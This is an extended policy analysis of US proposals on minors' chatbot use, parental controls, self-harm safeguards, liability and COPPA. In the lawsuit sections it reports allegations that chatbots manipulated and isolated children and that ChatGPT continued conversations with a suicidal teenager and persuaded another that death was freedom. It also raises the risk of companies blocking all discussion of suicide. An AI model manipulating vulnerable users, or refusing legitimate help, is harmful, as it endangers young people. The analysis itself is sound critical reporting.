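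Mullin's title overstates the problem, because the bill would impose a product design rather than a way of raising children. A parent could open a family account, relax every setting and never read the child's conversations. Mullin also writes that children under 13 may not use Gemini, but Google allows it with a parent's permission. He calls the conversation record "permanent", but the bill's section on family accounts doesn't use that word or set a period for keeping the record. Chatbot companies already store most conversations, so the added risk comes mainly from giving another person access to them.

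Although the bill's sponsors call family accounts an "option", the bill steers parents of teenagers toward them. If a parent consents without opening a family account, the company must lock the time, notification and purchase settings at their strictest level. A father who wants to let his seventeen-year-old use a chatbot for longer would have to open a family account, which would also give him access to her conversations, even if he didn't want it. OpenAI's current controls, which let parents set quiet hours but not read the chats, would not satisfy the bill. Congress could fix this by letting parents adjust settings without getting access to the conversations.

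### Teenagers' privacy and unsafe homes

Teenagers tell chatbots things they don't tell their parents. According to the findings in the Youth AI Privacy Act, another bill in Congress, about two-thirds of teenagers used chatbots in 2025, and a third had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation. A full record of a teenager's chats could therefore show a parent that a sixteen-year-old thinks she may be pregnant, or that a boy is wondering whether he is gay.

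Some parents would respond well, and a few would learn of a danger in time to help. But teenagers who know a parent can read their chats may stop raising such subjects. Schenck and AssembleDebug worried about this with a notice Google is preparing for Gemini, which would tell children that a parent will hear about chats related to self-harm. If parents could read every conversation, teenagers would have a stronger reason to keep quiet or switch to an account their parents don't know about.

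The risk is greatest when a child needs help because of a parent. Suppose a thirteen-year-old asks a chatbot whether it is normal for her stepfather to hit her. If he manages the family account, he can read the question. The bill's sections on consent and family accounts contain no exception for suspected abuse. Teenagers without an account would also be exposed, because the company must notify a parent when they try to open one.

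If no parent consented to a teenager's existing account, the company would have to close it, and for 90 days either the teenager or the parent could request a copy of the personal data in it. Depending on how regulators interpret "personal data", that could include messages the teenager wrote before the law existed, when nobody had told them a parent might see what they wrote.

A teenager whose parents are absent may get no answer to a request for consent, and without consent they couldn't open an account on a covered chatbot. The bill doesn't require identity documents to prove the family relationship, but Reason Foundation calls it vague on how a company should establish one. A teenager living with an aunt who isn't their legal guardian might have nobody who is clearly entitled to consent. OpenAI's default protections already cover that teenager because they depend on the user's age, not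 on a parent's cooperation.

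## Safeguards against sexual exploitation and self-harm, and who is liable

The White House's fourth point would have Congress require "features that reduce the risks" of sexual exploitation and self-harm, but it doesn't name any. Protections built in by the chatbot company apply even when a teenager's parents never set up any controls. Large chatbots already have some, and several families have sued, arguing that these features failed.

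### Features a chatbot could have

The most basic feature is a model trained to refuse requests for self-harm methods, or for a sexual scene with a user who has said she is fourteen. Where it can, ChatGPT is supposed to refuse only the unsafe part of a request. If a student asks about suicide for a school essay, it could discuss causes and prevention but leave out methods.

Limits on romantic role-play deal more directly with sexual exploitation. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes the chatbot more cautious about sexual, romantic and violent role-play. But this covers only what the chatbot says to a child. Adults can also use AI to exploit children, for instance by generating sexual images of them or drafting messages to win their trust, and a company can prevent that only by refusing the adult's request. The White House's wording is poorly suited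 to this case because the duty would fall only on services that minors are likely to use. An image generator used only by adults might not be covered, even if it generated sexual images of children.

Crisis referrals are easy to provide and already common. THE Journal (2025) reported that ChatGPT refers users to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an online directory of helplines elsewhere.

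ChatGPT also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, which can be unsafe as well as tiring. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI admitted that its safeguards had sometimes failed and named long conversations as a weak point. A reminder that the user can dismiss is a mild response to that problem. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI said it also planned to send conversations that show acute distress to a slower "reasoning" model, which it said follows safety rules more consistently.

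The most intrusive feature is an alert to another person, usually a parent.

### One alert, from message to parent

If a sixteen-year-old whose ChatGPT account is linked to her mother's writes that she plans to end her life, the chatbot should answer immediately with sympathy and a helpline number. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that software also flags the message for a small team of trained reviewers, who look for signs of acute distress. If they find any, OpenAI notifies the mother by text, email or push notification. She learns that her daughter may be at serious risk and gets links to crisis resources, but she can't read the conversation.

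The human review takes time. OpenAI tries to finish reviews within an hour for Trusted Contact, a similar feature for adults, but its help page for parents gives no target time. The mother may also be asleep. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company was still deciding at launch when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

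The process depends on a linked account. If linking is as rare as it is on Snapchat, nearly all teenagers who send such a message would get only a helpline number. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) pointed out that the mandatory reporting rules for human therapists did not apply to ChatGPT, so OpenAI sent these alerts voluntarily.

### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

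In October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died, Megan Garcia brought the best-known early case against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the app had caused his death. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) reviews the court files in this and similar cases. In May 2025, the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the claims concerned defects, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". On that reasoning, families can sue over a missing safety feature more easily than over something the chatbot said.

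The case never reached trial. Garcia and three other families who had sued the company settled, and their cases ended in October 2026. According to Moen, the private suits had alleged that the chatbots manipulated and isolated children and exposed them to sexual content. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection that month. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company is still operating while it looks for a buyer.

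The main case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued that August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, Fortune (2025) reported. They also say that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

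OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing that November, it argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). If the count is right, ChatGPT would have satisfied a law that required only crisis referrals. Referrals may have helped other people, but this case is a reason not to rely on them alone.

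In January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', so the parties could handle shared evidence and legal questions together (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). Lawyers expect a newer case, over 15-year-old Mathias Habib, to join them. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations over three months and convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. No court has tested this account. If it is accurate, the danger may have built up through conversations that looked like philosophy homework, which would be much harder for software to flag than a stated suicide plan.

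Eight state attorneys general took a different approach on 14 October 2026, accusing OpenAI mainly of claiming, including to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state that shows the company misled its customers may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, and in September a federal judge returned it to state court (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

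As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Moen. The suits are good evidence of what families believe happened and which safeguards they think were missing, but not of how often chatbots contribute to a suicide.

### How often safeguards fail

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has the best figures on frequency. It estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users at the time, so this is over a million people a week. The estimate covers all ages, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for teenagers.

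The figure also isn't a count of people whom ChatGPT put in danger. Many were presumably suicidal before they opened the app, and talking to it may have made some safer. But the figure means that a small failure rate could affect many people.

OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm that it chose for their difficulty, so the results don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. The company's own automated system judged that the newest version of GPT-5 responded as desired in 91% of the conversations, compared with 77% for the previous version.

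A later post, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, but did not give the starting rate. An increase from 40% to 60% would fit that description, as would one from 60% to 90%, but a parent would regard those results very differently.

The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI in 2025 agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time. A statute that required chatbots to respond "appropriately" to a suicidal teenager would therefore leave a lot of room for disagreement, even among experts acting in good faith.

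### The objection to monitoring chats

Privacy advocates could reasonably object that the fourth point would lead companies to monitor children's private conversations, even though the White House doesn't ask Congress to require it. A chatbot can't give a suicidal teenager a helpline number unless software reads what she has written, and a company can't alert her mother unless a person or a program decides that her message is serious.

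The strength of the objection depends on how widely the message is shared. It is weakest for automatic classification, in which software labels a message as a possible sign of danger. The chatbot already has to process every message to answer it, so classification puts the text to a new use but doesn't show it to anyone else. Classification is all a chatbot needs to refuse a request or provide a helpline number.

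Storage is a larger step, because a label can stay with a person after the conversation ends. OpenAI now keeps "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can consult only if a later one raises a serious safety concern. They could help detect a danger that only becomes clear over several days. The company keeps them "only for a limited time" but doesn't state how long. In its tests, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes about very sensitive conversations.

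Human review means that a stranger reads the teenager's conversation. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that people at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Their complaint concerns ChatGPT users in general, not safety alerts specifically, but a teenager might feel the same way if she learned that a reviewer had read what she wrote in a crisis. Human review also protects her, because without it the software's false alarms would go straight to her parents.

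The last step, disclosure to a parent or the police, is the hardest to undo. A parent can't forget an alert that turns out to be wrong, and a police visit can itself endanger a person in distress.

Congress could set separate rules for these steps, requiring classification and crisis referrals for all minors, a deadline for deleting labels, and human review before any disclosure. A law that required only "detection" would leave each company to decide which steps should follow.

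### Why most alerts could be false

Even an accurate detector produces many false alerts when the danger is rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a very good test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose that 0.15% of the 100,000 minors on the earlier hypothetical chatbot are in real danger in a given week. The 0.15% is OpenAI's rate for signs of suicidal planning among users of all ages, and the other figures are invented. The software flags 90% of the minors in danger and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Human reviewers then pass on 95% of the real cases and 10% of the false ones.

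| Stage | Teenagers in danger | Teenagers not in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Using the chatbot that week | 150 | 99,850 |
| Flagged by the software | 135 | about 1,000 |
| Passed on to parents by reviewers | 128 | about 100 |

Review would reduce the share of false alarms from about 88% of flags to 44% of alerts, which seems tolerable when a child's life may be at stake. But each week the reviewers would read the conversations of about 1,000 teenagers who were in no danger. Of the 150 teenagers in danger, the software would miss 15 and the reviewers another 7.

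If real danger were as rare as the disease in OpenAI's comparison, the software would correctly flag 9 of 10 teenagers in danger but wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

If the false flags fell at random, about 41% of the teenagers would get at least one within a year. They would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, though, such as a girl who writes horror stories or a boy who quotes bleak song lyrics. Fewer families would then get a false alert, but some would get several and might start to ignore the alerts.

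When OpenAI launched the alerts, it acknowledged that some would be false alarms but argued that "it's better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. That is probably right for most families, since an awkward conversation does far less harm than a missed warning. The argument is weaker when the parent is the reason for the child's distress. A law that punished companies only for missed cases would push them to lower the threshold for an alert, which would hurt those children.

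### What the liability clause asks for

The White House's sixth point, the warning about excessive litigation, has two targets. The first, "ambiguous standards about permissible content", is fairly narrow. It would be a reason to oppose a ban on chatbot replies that are "harmful to minors", for example, because a company couldn't easily tell whether a frank answer about contraception was allowed.

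The second, "open-ended liability", is broader and less clear. A law can leave open who may sue, which harms count, how much a company may have to pay, or what the company should have done. A law that covered only suicide and sexual exploitation, and let only a regulator enforce it, would limit who may sue and which harms count, even if its standard of conduct was vague.

The clause concerns laws Congress might write. It doesn't recommend that Congress end existing lawsuits, most of which rest on ordinary state law about negligence, defective products and misleading claims.

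Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that plaintiffs can now base claims on particular software features without first proving that all software is a product. Even defendants who eventually win may face broad demands for internal test results and risk assessments well before trial. Meeting these demands is expensive for a small company, but they are one of the few ways outsiders learn what a company knew about its own safeguards.

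### Three ways to write the duty

Congress could list the features it wants, require companies to have "reasonable policies", or impose a duty of care, which has divided the House and Senate. None of the three settles who can sue. Courts seldom let individuals sue under a federal statute that doesn't give them that right. Without it, enforcement would fall to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission and to state attorneys general if Congress included them.

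Families could still sue under state law unless Congress preempted their claims. In most states, a company's breach of a safety statute helps a family prove negligence. Compliance helps the company's defence but usually doesn't end the case.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old spends three months discussing death with a chatbot. It shows him a helpline number five times and continues the conversation, and he comes to harm.

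If the law lists features, such as helpline numbers, break reminders and a ban on sexual role-play with minors, a regulator has to show that one was missing or didn't work. The company can use its records to defend itself, and in this case it would probably win, because the helpline number appeared. A list is easy to comply with and enforce, but it goes out of date. A list from early 2024 might not have covered long conversations, which OpenAI publicly named as a weak point only in August 2025.

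Under a "reasonable policies" standard, the company must have a plan for the risk and follow it. The regulator has to show that the plan was inadequate or that the company ignored it, but doesn't have to show that this failure injured a child. In this case, the regulator could ask whether the company had tested its safeguards in conversations lasting weeks. The company would need to produce the tests or give a good reason for not running them. What is reasonable could depend on the company's size, so a start-up might not need trained reviewers working overnight. Companies might respond to the standard by producing impressive documents and changing little else.

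A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. The regulator could argue that the company should have ended the conversation or sent it for human review, even if no list or policy mentioned either. The company would have to defend its product decisions, and having a policy wouldn't be enough. If Congress also let families sue, they would normally have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury.

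Causation is often the hardest part of these cases to prove. OpenAI disputes it in the Raine case by pointing to the boy's earlier suicidal thoughts. eDiscovery Today's *Case that Will Rewrite AI* (2026) adds that it can be difficult to work out why a language model gave a particular reply, which makes it difficult to trace the reply to a specific design flaw. Families may therefore struggle to enforce a duty of care, even if it places open-ended obligations on companies.

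A statutory duty would at least remove one common defence. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That case concerns a user's violence against others, which the White House's fourth point doesn't cover, but a company sued over a teenager's suicide could make a similar argument. If Congress had imposed a duty to protect minors from self-harm, the company couldn't claim that it had no duty to act, though it could still claim that it didn't know about the danger.

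Liability also affects whether companies look for danger. The Raines' lawyers can use OpenAI's detection of the problem against it, because a company that notices a danger and does nothing looks worse than one that never noticed. Under a vague duty, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to detect less. A law that explicitly required detection would remove that option, which is a good reason to include at least a short list of required features in any such law.

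### Too weak or too vague

Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, thinks the White House asks for too little. *Quick React* (Winters, 2026) calls reducing the risks "a squishy standard" that would leave large technology companies to choose when and how to protect people. Taken literally, the wording supports him, because the White House doesn't say how much reduction is enough. A service that reduced the risk of self-harm slightly by showing a helpline number once a month would meet the standard.

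Congress could fix this by adding a measurable target, such as a maximum failure rate in independent tests. The disagreement among OpenAI's clinicians suggests such a test would work well for clear failures, like supplying a method of suicide, and less well for judging whether a reply was kind enough. Winters puts more weight on enforcement and wants more money for federal and state consumer-protection agencies. A strict standard would achieve little if the responsible agency had no staff to check compliance.

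Winters also objects to a sentence in the framework's final section that seeks to stop states from penalising AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". He calls this a "MASSIVE red flag", because action against developers is one of the few ways to deal with AI-driven crimes such as deepfakes. The sentence would probably matter more for sexual exploitation than for self-harm. A student who uses a developer's model to make a fake nude image of a classmate breaks the law as a third party, so the developer could invoke the protection. In a case like Raine's, the family is complaining about what the chatbot itself did.

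The industry's main argument for clear rules is that companies can build the safeguards a law describes but can't predict what every future jury will expect. A start-up can add a helpline number and a break reminder in a week. If it faces unlimited claims over anything its chatbot says to an unhappy teenager, its safest choice may be to block all discussion of suicide, and then a boy worried about a suicidal friend gets no answer.

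NetChoice made a more general version of this case in its response to the framework. Its policy director credited the internet's growth to "a light-touch regulatory environment" and argued that AI needs the same, in place of fifty conflicting sets of rules. The statement doesn't cover self-harm features or the liability clause. But its warning about age checks also applies here, because a law requiring companies to block lawful discussion of suicide could face the same constitutional objections.

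NetChoice's comparison with the early internet is less persuasive on child safety, because state attorneys general now make complaints about ChatGPT that closely resemble those they made about social media. Clear rules can also leave out important products. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. For example, a law that required crisis referrals only from companion apps might not cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case.

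## Applying children's privacy law to AI

In its fifth point, the White House asks Congress to affirm that "existing child privacy protections apply to AI systems". The main federal protection is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which limits what online services may do with personal information they collect from children under 13. Congress left the details to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which last amended its COPPA rule in 2025. Companies had until 22 April 2026, about a month after the framework came out, to comply with most of the amendments.

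COPPA covers all commercial online services, so it already applies to chatbots. But a company that doesn't know a user is under 13 often has no duties to that user. The law is also more lenient with companies that train their own AI on children's data than with companies that give the data to others.

### When COPPA applies

Under the current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* in the eCFR, a company has duties if its service is "directed to children", or if it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting or keeping a child's personal information. Non-profit organisations are mostly exempt.

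The FTC decides whether a service is directed to children by looking at factors such as its subject matter, characters, music and advertising. It can also consider marketing plans, user reviews and the ages of people who use similar services. An app that lets five-year-olds talk to a cartoon bear would clearly be directed to children, and its maker would have to treat every user as a child. A service that appeals to children but is mainly for older people, such as a chatbot that plays a popular superhero, may instead ask users' ages in a neutral way and apply COPPA only to those under 13.

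A general-purpose chatbot probably isn't directed to children, so under COPPA its maker has duties only towards users it knows are under 13. The FTC says COPPA doesn't require such a company to investigate users' ages. COPPA's test is much narrower than the White House's "likely to be accessed by minors" standard.

Once COPPA applies, the company must tell a parent what information it wants to collect and how it will use it. It must then get verifiable parental consent, using a method reasonably designed to show that the person consenting is the child's parent. The eCFR text lists acceptable methods, including a signed form, a payment-card transaction, a video call and a check of an identity document. If the company doesn't disclose the data to anyone else, it may use an email or text message with a further confirmation step. Some of these methods show only that the person is an adult. Parental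 attestation on phones has the same weakness.

Parents can later review the child's data, have the company delete it, and refuse further collection or use. The company must keep the data secure and may not make a child disclose more than an activity reasonably requires. The FTC can seek civil penalties from companies that break the rule, and state attorneys general can sue in federal court on behalf of their residents. COPPA itself doesn't let parents sue.

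### What the law requires for a chatbot's data

Suppose a ten-year-old uses a chatbot and the company knows her age. Her name, email address and phone number are personal information, and so are her device's identifier and IP address if they can be used to recognise her over time and across services. The company needs a parent's consent to open an ordinary account with these details.

A child's prompts can be personal information under the federal children's privacy rule (COPPA), even though she chose to type them. A message that gives her full name and street address qualifies. The rule also covers information about a child or her parents that a company combines with an identifier, so "My parents are getting divorced" qualifies if the company stores it with her account name. A question about long division might not qualify by itself, but a company would struggle to separate such questions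 from the rest of her chat history.

A recording of a child's voice is also personal information, but a company may collect one without parental consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to answer the child's request, and deletes it immediately. A voice assistant without accounts could meet these conditions, but not if it keeps recordings to improve its speech recognition.

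Photographs that show a child count as personal information, and the 2025 amendments added biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, voiceprints and facial templates. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) explains that the agency had proposed to cover all "data derived from" a child's voice, gait or face. The agency dropped that wording because some derived data can't identify anyone. A score for how sad a child sounds would therefore not be a biometric identifier, but the recording used to produce it would still be personal information.

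The FTC also refused to exempt biometric data that a company deletes promptly. kidSAFE, which certifies companies' compliance with COPPA, had suggested an exception for photographs that a service turns into cartoon avatars and then discards. A chatbot company therefore needs parental consent to collect a ten-year-old's selfie for an avatar, even if it deletes the selfie immediately afterward.

The amended rule's limits on retention apply to chatbots that remember a child from one conversation to the next. A company may keep a child's data only as long as it reasonably needs to for the specific purposes it collected the data for, and never indefinitely. It must publish a written policy that gives those purposes, the business need for keeping the data, and a timeframe for deleting it. A memory feature that keeps "she is afraid of dogs" until someone removes it would break this rule. The company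 could comply by deleting memories after a set period, though it would have to justify the length of that period.

The rule is least clear about traits that a company infers. If the ten-year-old often asks about calories, software might label her as worried about her weight. A consumer group asked the FTC to treat inferences about a child as information "concerning the child". The agency replied that COPPA can't cover inferences drawn from sources other than the child, but it didn't clearly say whether COPPA covers inferences drawn from her own messages. COPPA covers the messages themselves, so a parent can ask to have them deleted. But a company could argue that it didn't collect the label from her and may therefore keep it.

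The FTC proposed rules on when a school could authorise data collection in place of parents, but postponed them because the Department of Education was planning changes to its own rules on student records. Companies that sell AI tutors to schools still have to rely on the FTC's older guidance.

### Training on children's conversations

Companies must let parents agree to the collection and use of a child's data without agreeing to its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The 2025 amendments also require companies to get separate verifiable consent for any disclosure that isn't integral. The FTC says disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral.

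A toy bear might send a child's questions to an outside AI company, which generates the answers. The bear can't talk without this step, so the parent's main consent covers it. If the AI company also wants to train its next model on the conversations, the toymaker must ask the parent for separate consent and can't disable the bear if the parent refuses. The toymaker may ask both questions on the same screen, but the parent must take a separate action to agree to the training, and the design must not mislead them.

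A toymaker that builds its own AI needs only the parent's main consent to train it on the child's data, because the company that collected the data is also the one using it. The toymaker can include training in the list of uses it gives the parent. COPPA gives parents no right to accept the toy but refuse the training. They can withdraw permission for further use of the data, but the company may then generally end the service.

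The distinction limits how many companies hold a child's conversations, which reduces the risk of a leak. But it doesn't address most parents' likely worries about training, such as whether a model might repeat something their child wrote, which could happen whichever company trained it. The rule also favours large AI companies that deal directly with children over small ones that buy their AI from another company.

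Other parts of the rule restrict in-house training a little. A company that got consent only for answering questions needs new consent before it trains on the answers, because that is a material change in use. The retention limit also applies to stored conversations. The FTC had proposed to bar companies from keeping children's data for any "secondary purpose", but it dropped that wording. A company can therefore name training as one of its original purposes and keep conversations for as long as is reasonably necessary for training. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had asked for guidance that most children's data used in machine learning should be anonymised and aggregated, but the amended rule doesn't require this.

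Deletion is hard to apply to a trained model. Under the eCFR text, deleting data means ensuring that nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business. Removing a chat from storage meets that definition for the stored copy, but training on the chat and many other texts may have changed billions of numbers inside the model. The rule doesn't address whether the chat is still retrievable from the model. A parent could argue that it is, because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. The company could reply that nobody retrieves chats from a model in the normal course of business.

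### What "affirm" would change

Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Juggles Kids Privacy And Innovation Push* (2026) interprets the White House as asking Congress to clarify how existing rules limit the use of children's data for training and advertising. Clarifying those limits is more useful than affirming that the rules apply, which hardly anyone disputes.

The FTC's position on AI training would benefit most from clarification. It appears in the agency's explanation of the 2025 amendments but not in the text of the rule, which mentions only disclosures that are "integral". A company could argue in court that sharing chats for training is integral to a chatbot that has to keep improving. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The agency could also change its position. In *FTC issues COPPA Policy Statement*, the law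 firm McDermott expects the FTC to propose more amendments and thinks it could reconsider a new consent requirement for sharing data. If Congress put the position on AI training into the statute, neither a judge nor a later commission could remove it.

The White House describes existing protections as "including limits on data collection for model training and targeted advertising". This overstates the law on training. COPPA has no specific limit on collecting data to train a company's own model, so only its general requirement of notice and consent applies. Congress could create a specific limit by requiring separate consent for all training on children's data, but that would be a new protection, and the White House asked only for existing ones.

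The description fits advertising better. The FTC requires a parent's opt-in consent before a company uses a child's personal information to target advertising, and the company can't exclude a child whose parent refuses. But companies don't need consent for contextual advertising, which depends on what the child is looking at, if they collect only a device identifier or something similar.

Contextual and targeted advertising are harder to separate on a chatbot than on a website. An advertisement for football boots beside a question about football boots is contextual, but it is targeted if the chatbot chose it because the child mentioned last month that they had joined a team. Some organisations told the FTC that AI had already made contextual advertising resemble targeted advertising, but the agency did not change how it treats contextual advertising.

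### Two children on the same chatbot

An 11-year-old and a 15-year-old use a general chatbot, and both entered false birth years that make them adults. As long as the company believes them, COPPA protects neither. The company can store their conversations and train on them under the same terms as everyone else's.

The girl might reveal her age, for example by writing that her twelfth birthday is on Saturday. According to the FTC, a company can gain actual knowledge without an age check. If a human reviewer reads the message, perhaps because software flagged the conversation for signs of distress, the company would find it hard to deny that it knew her age. It's less clear whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed.

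Then the company introduces an age check, which correctly identifies both users. The FTC's *COPPA* enforcement statement of February 2026 gives almost exactly this example. A check that identifies a user as 11 gives a general service actual knowledge that the user is a child. The company now has to get a parent's consent or stop collecting the girl's data. The rule also covers data that a company "maintains", so the company can't simply keep her old conversations. Many companies would probably close the account and delete the conversations, because that is cheaper than contacting a parent. Her earlier messages may already have been used to train a model, and the company could argue that it didn't know her age at the time.

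The age check gives the boy no additional privacy protection under COPPA, even though he has given up more information about himself, possibly including a scan of his face. The company may move him to a teen version with stricter filters, but it can still train on his conversations and target advertising at him unless another law or its own policy prevents it. If the company had promised not to do these things, the FTC could act, since breaking such a promise is a deceptive practice.

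The result for the girl depends on how precise the age check is. OpenAI's age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18, which alone wouldn't show that she is under 13. Google's default age ranges for Android apps include one for children up to 12, so an app that receives this signal can hardly claim not to know that she is under 13. A company that wanted to avoid COPPA could choose a check that only separates minors from adults. The White House's age-assurance sentence would allow this, because it doesn't specify which ages a service has to distinguish.

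Age estimates also mistake some teenagers for children under 13. The FTC includes age estimation in its definition of age verification, so a face scan that returns an age of 11 seems to count as identifying a child. Even if the user is really 13 or 14, the company would have to ask their parents for consent or find a better way to check their age.

According to Mondaq's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA*, FTC officials say that age checks show when existing duties apply and do not create new ones. That is legally correct, but it makes little practical difference to a company that has never asked users their ages, because its duties towards a child under 13 begin when it checks. COPPA therefore gives the company a reason not to ask. The White House's age-assurance requirement would remove much of that incentive if the checks identified children under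 13. In that case, it would do far more than the fifth point to extend COPPA's protections to children on general chatbots.

### Data collected to check ages

A company checking ages may need a selfie to find out that a user is a child, but it needs consent before it collects a child's selfie. Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026) reports that FTC leaders acknowledged this "chicken-versus-egg" dilemma at a workshop in January 2026.

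When the FTC amended its children's privacy rule in 2025, an industry group asked for permission to collect photographs for age estimation without parental consent. The agency declined, replying that it had not proposed such an exception. It also clarified that an age obtained from a source other than the child, such as a reliable third-party platform, doesn't count as information collected from the child. Age signals from Apple and Google may therefore avoid the consent requirement, but face scans do not.

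The FTC announced that it would not bring COPPA cases against general or mixed-audience services for collecting data without consent in order to determine a user's age. IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices* dates the announcement to 25 February 2026. The FTC set six conditions. Companies must use the data only to determine age, delete it promptly, protect it and mention it in their privacy policies. They must also check that any outside firm can keep the data safe and will delete it, and take reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be accurate. They must still follow the rest of COPPA.

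Under the first condition, an age-check company can't use children's selfies to train a better age estimator. The accuracy condition is weaker because the agency didn't set a maximum error rate.

The statement is also a fairly fragile basis for a national system of age checks, because it covers only the FTC's own enforcement and the agency can withdraw it. State attorneys general, who can also enforce COPPA, made no similar commitment. The FTC said it would review the rule in the following months to deal with age checks permanently. A federal statute requiring age assurance would also need to settle how COPPA treats age checks, or companies would have to choose between checking ages and complying with the law.

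### FTC inquiries and orders

On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to answer questions about their consumer chatbots (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The FTC was concerned that chatbots generally communicate "like a friend or confidant", which may lead children to trust them. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, test for harm and enforce their age limits. It also asked how they use or share personal information from conversations, according to *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

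The inquiry is a study and doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. By early December 2026, the FTC appeared to have published no findings from it. That isn't unusual, since an earlier study of this kind, on social media and video streaming, took almost four years. But Congress has meanwhile been writing chatbot bills without the best available source on what companies do with children's conversations.

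The FTC also sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links them to concerns about the risks of advanced AI models, and they don't seem to be about children's data.

AI toys may offer easier cases, because a toy for five-year-olds is plainly directed to children and the FTC wouldn't have to prove that the maker knew any child's age. In March 2026, a group of senators urged the agency to investigate possible COPPA violations by companies that sell AI toys, noting that an Amazon search for "AI toys" returned more than 2,000 results (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

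In earlier settlements, the FTC made companies delete AI models as well as data. In 2022, it accused WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, of collecting children's data through its weight-loss app Kurbo without proper consent. The company agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms developed with it. A 2023 order against Edmodo, an online classroom service, included a similar requirement. Also in 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant for too long. It had to delete some recordings and could no longer use them to train its algorithms.

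Ordering a company to destroy a model is a strong deterrent because the company loses the benefit of data it collected illegally. For a large chatbot, the order might be out of proportion, since children's conversations could be a tiny part of the training data for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The company would then have good reason to fight the order in court. Kurbo and Edmodo settled, so their cases didn't test how far the FTC's power extends. A requirement to keep children's data out of training sets would be much cheaper to follow than an order to start again.

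Even large, ordinary COPPA cases can take years. The Justice Department sued TikTok in 2024 over data from children under 13, and the company agreed to pay $400 million in August 2026, according to CBS News' *TikTok to pay $400 million to settle claims it violated children's online*. A federal judge rejected the deal on 21 September. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that the deal would also have cancelled a 2019 settlement over the same law.

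### Extending COPPA to teenagers

The best-known proposal to cover teenagers is the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, often called COPPA 2.0. Duball mentions it among the bills in which lawmakers have debated what a company must know about a user's age. The Senate passed a version in July 2024 as part of a larger package, but it did not become law.

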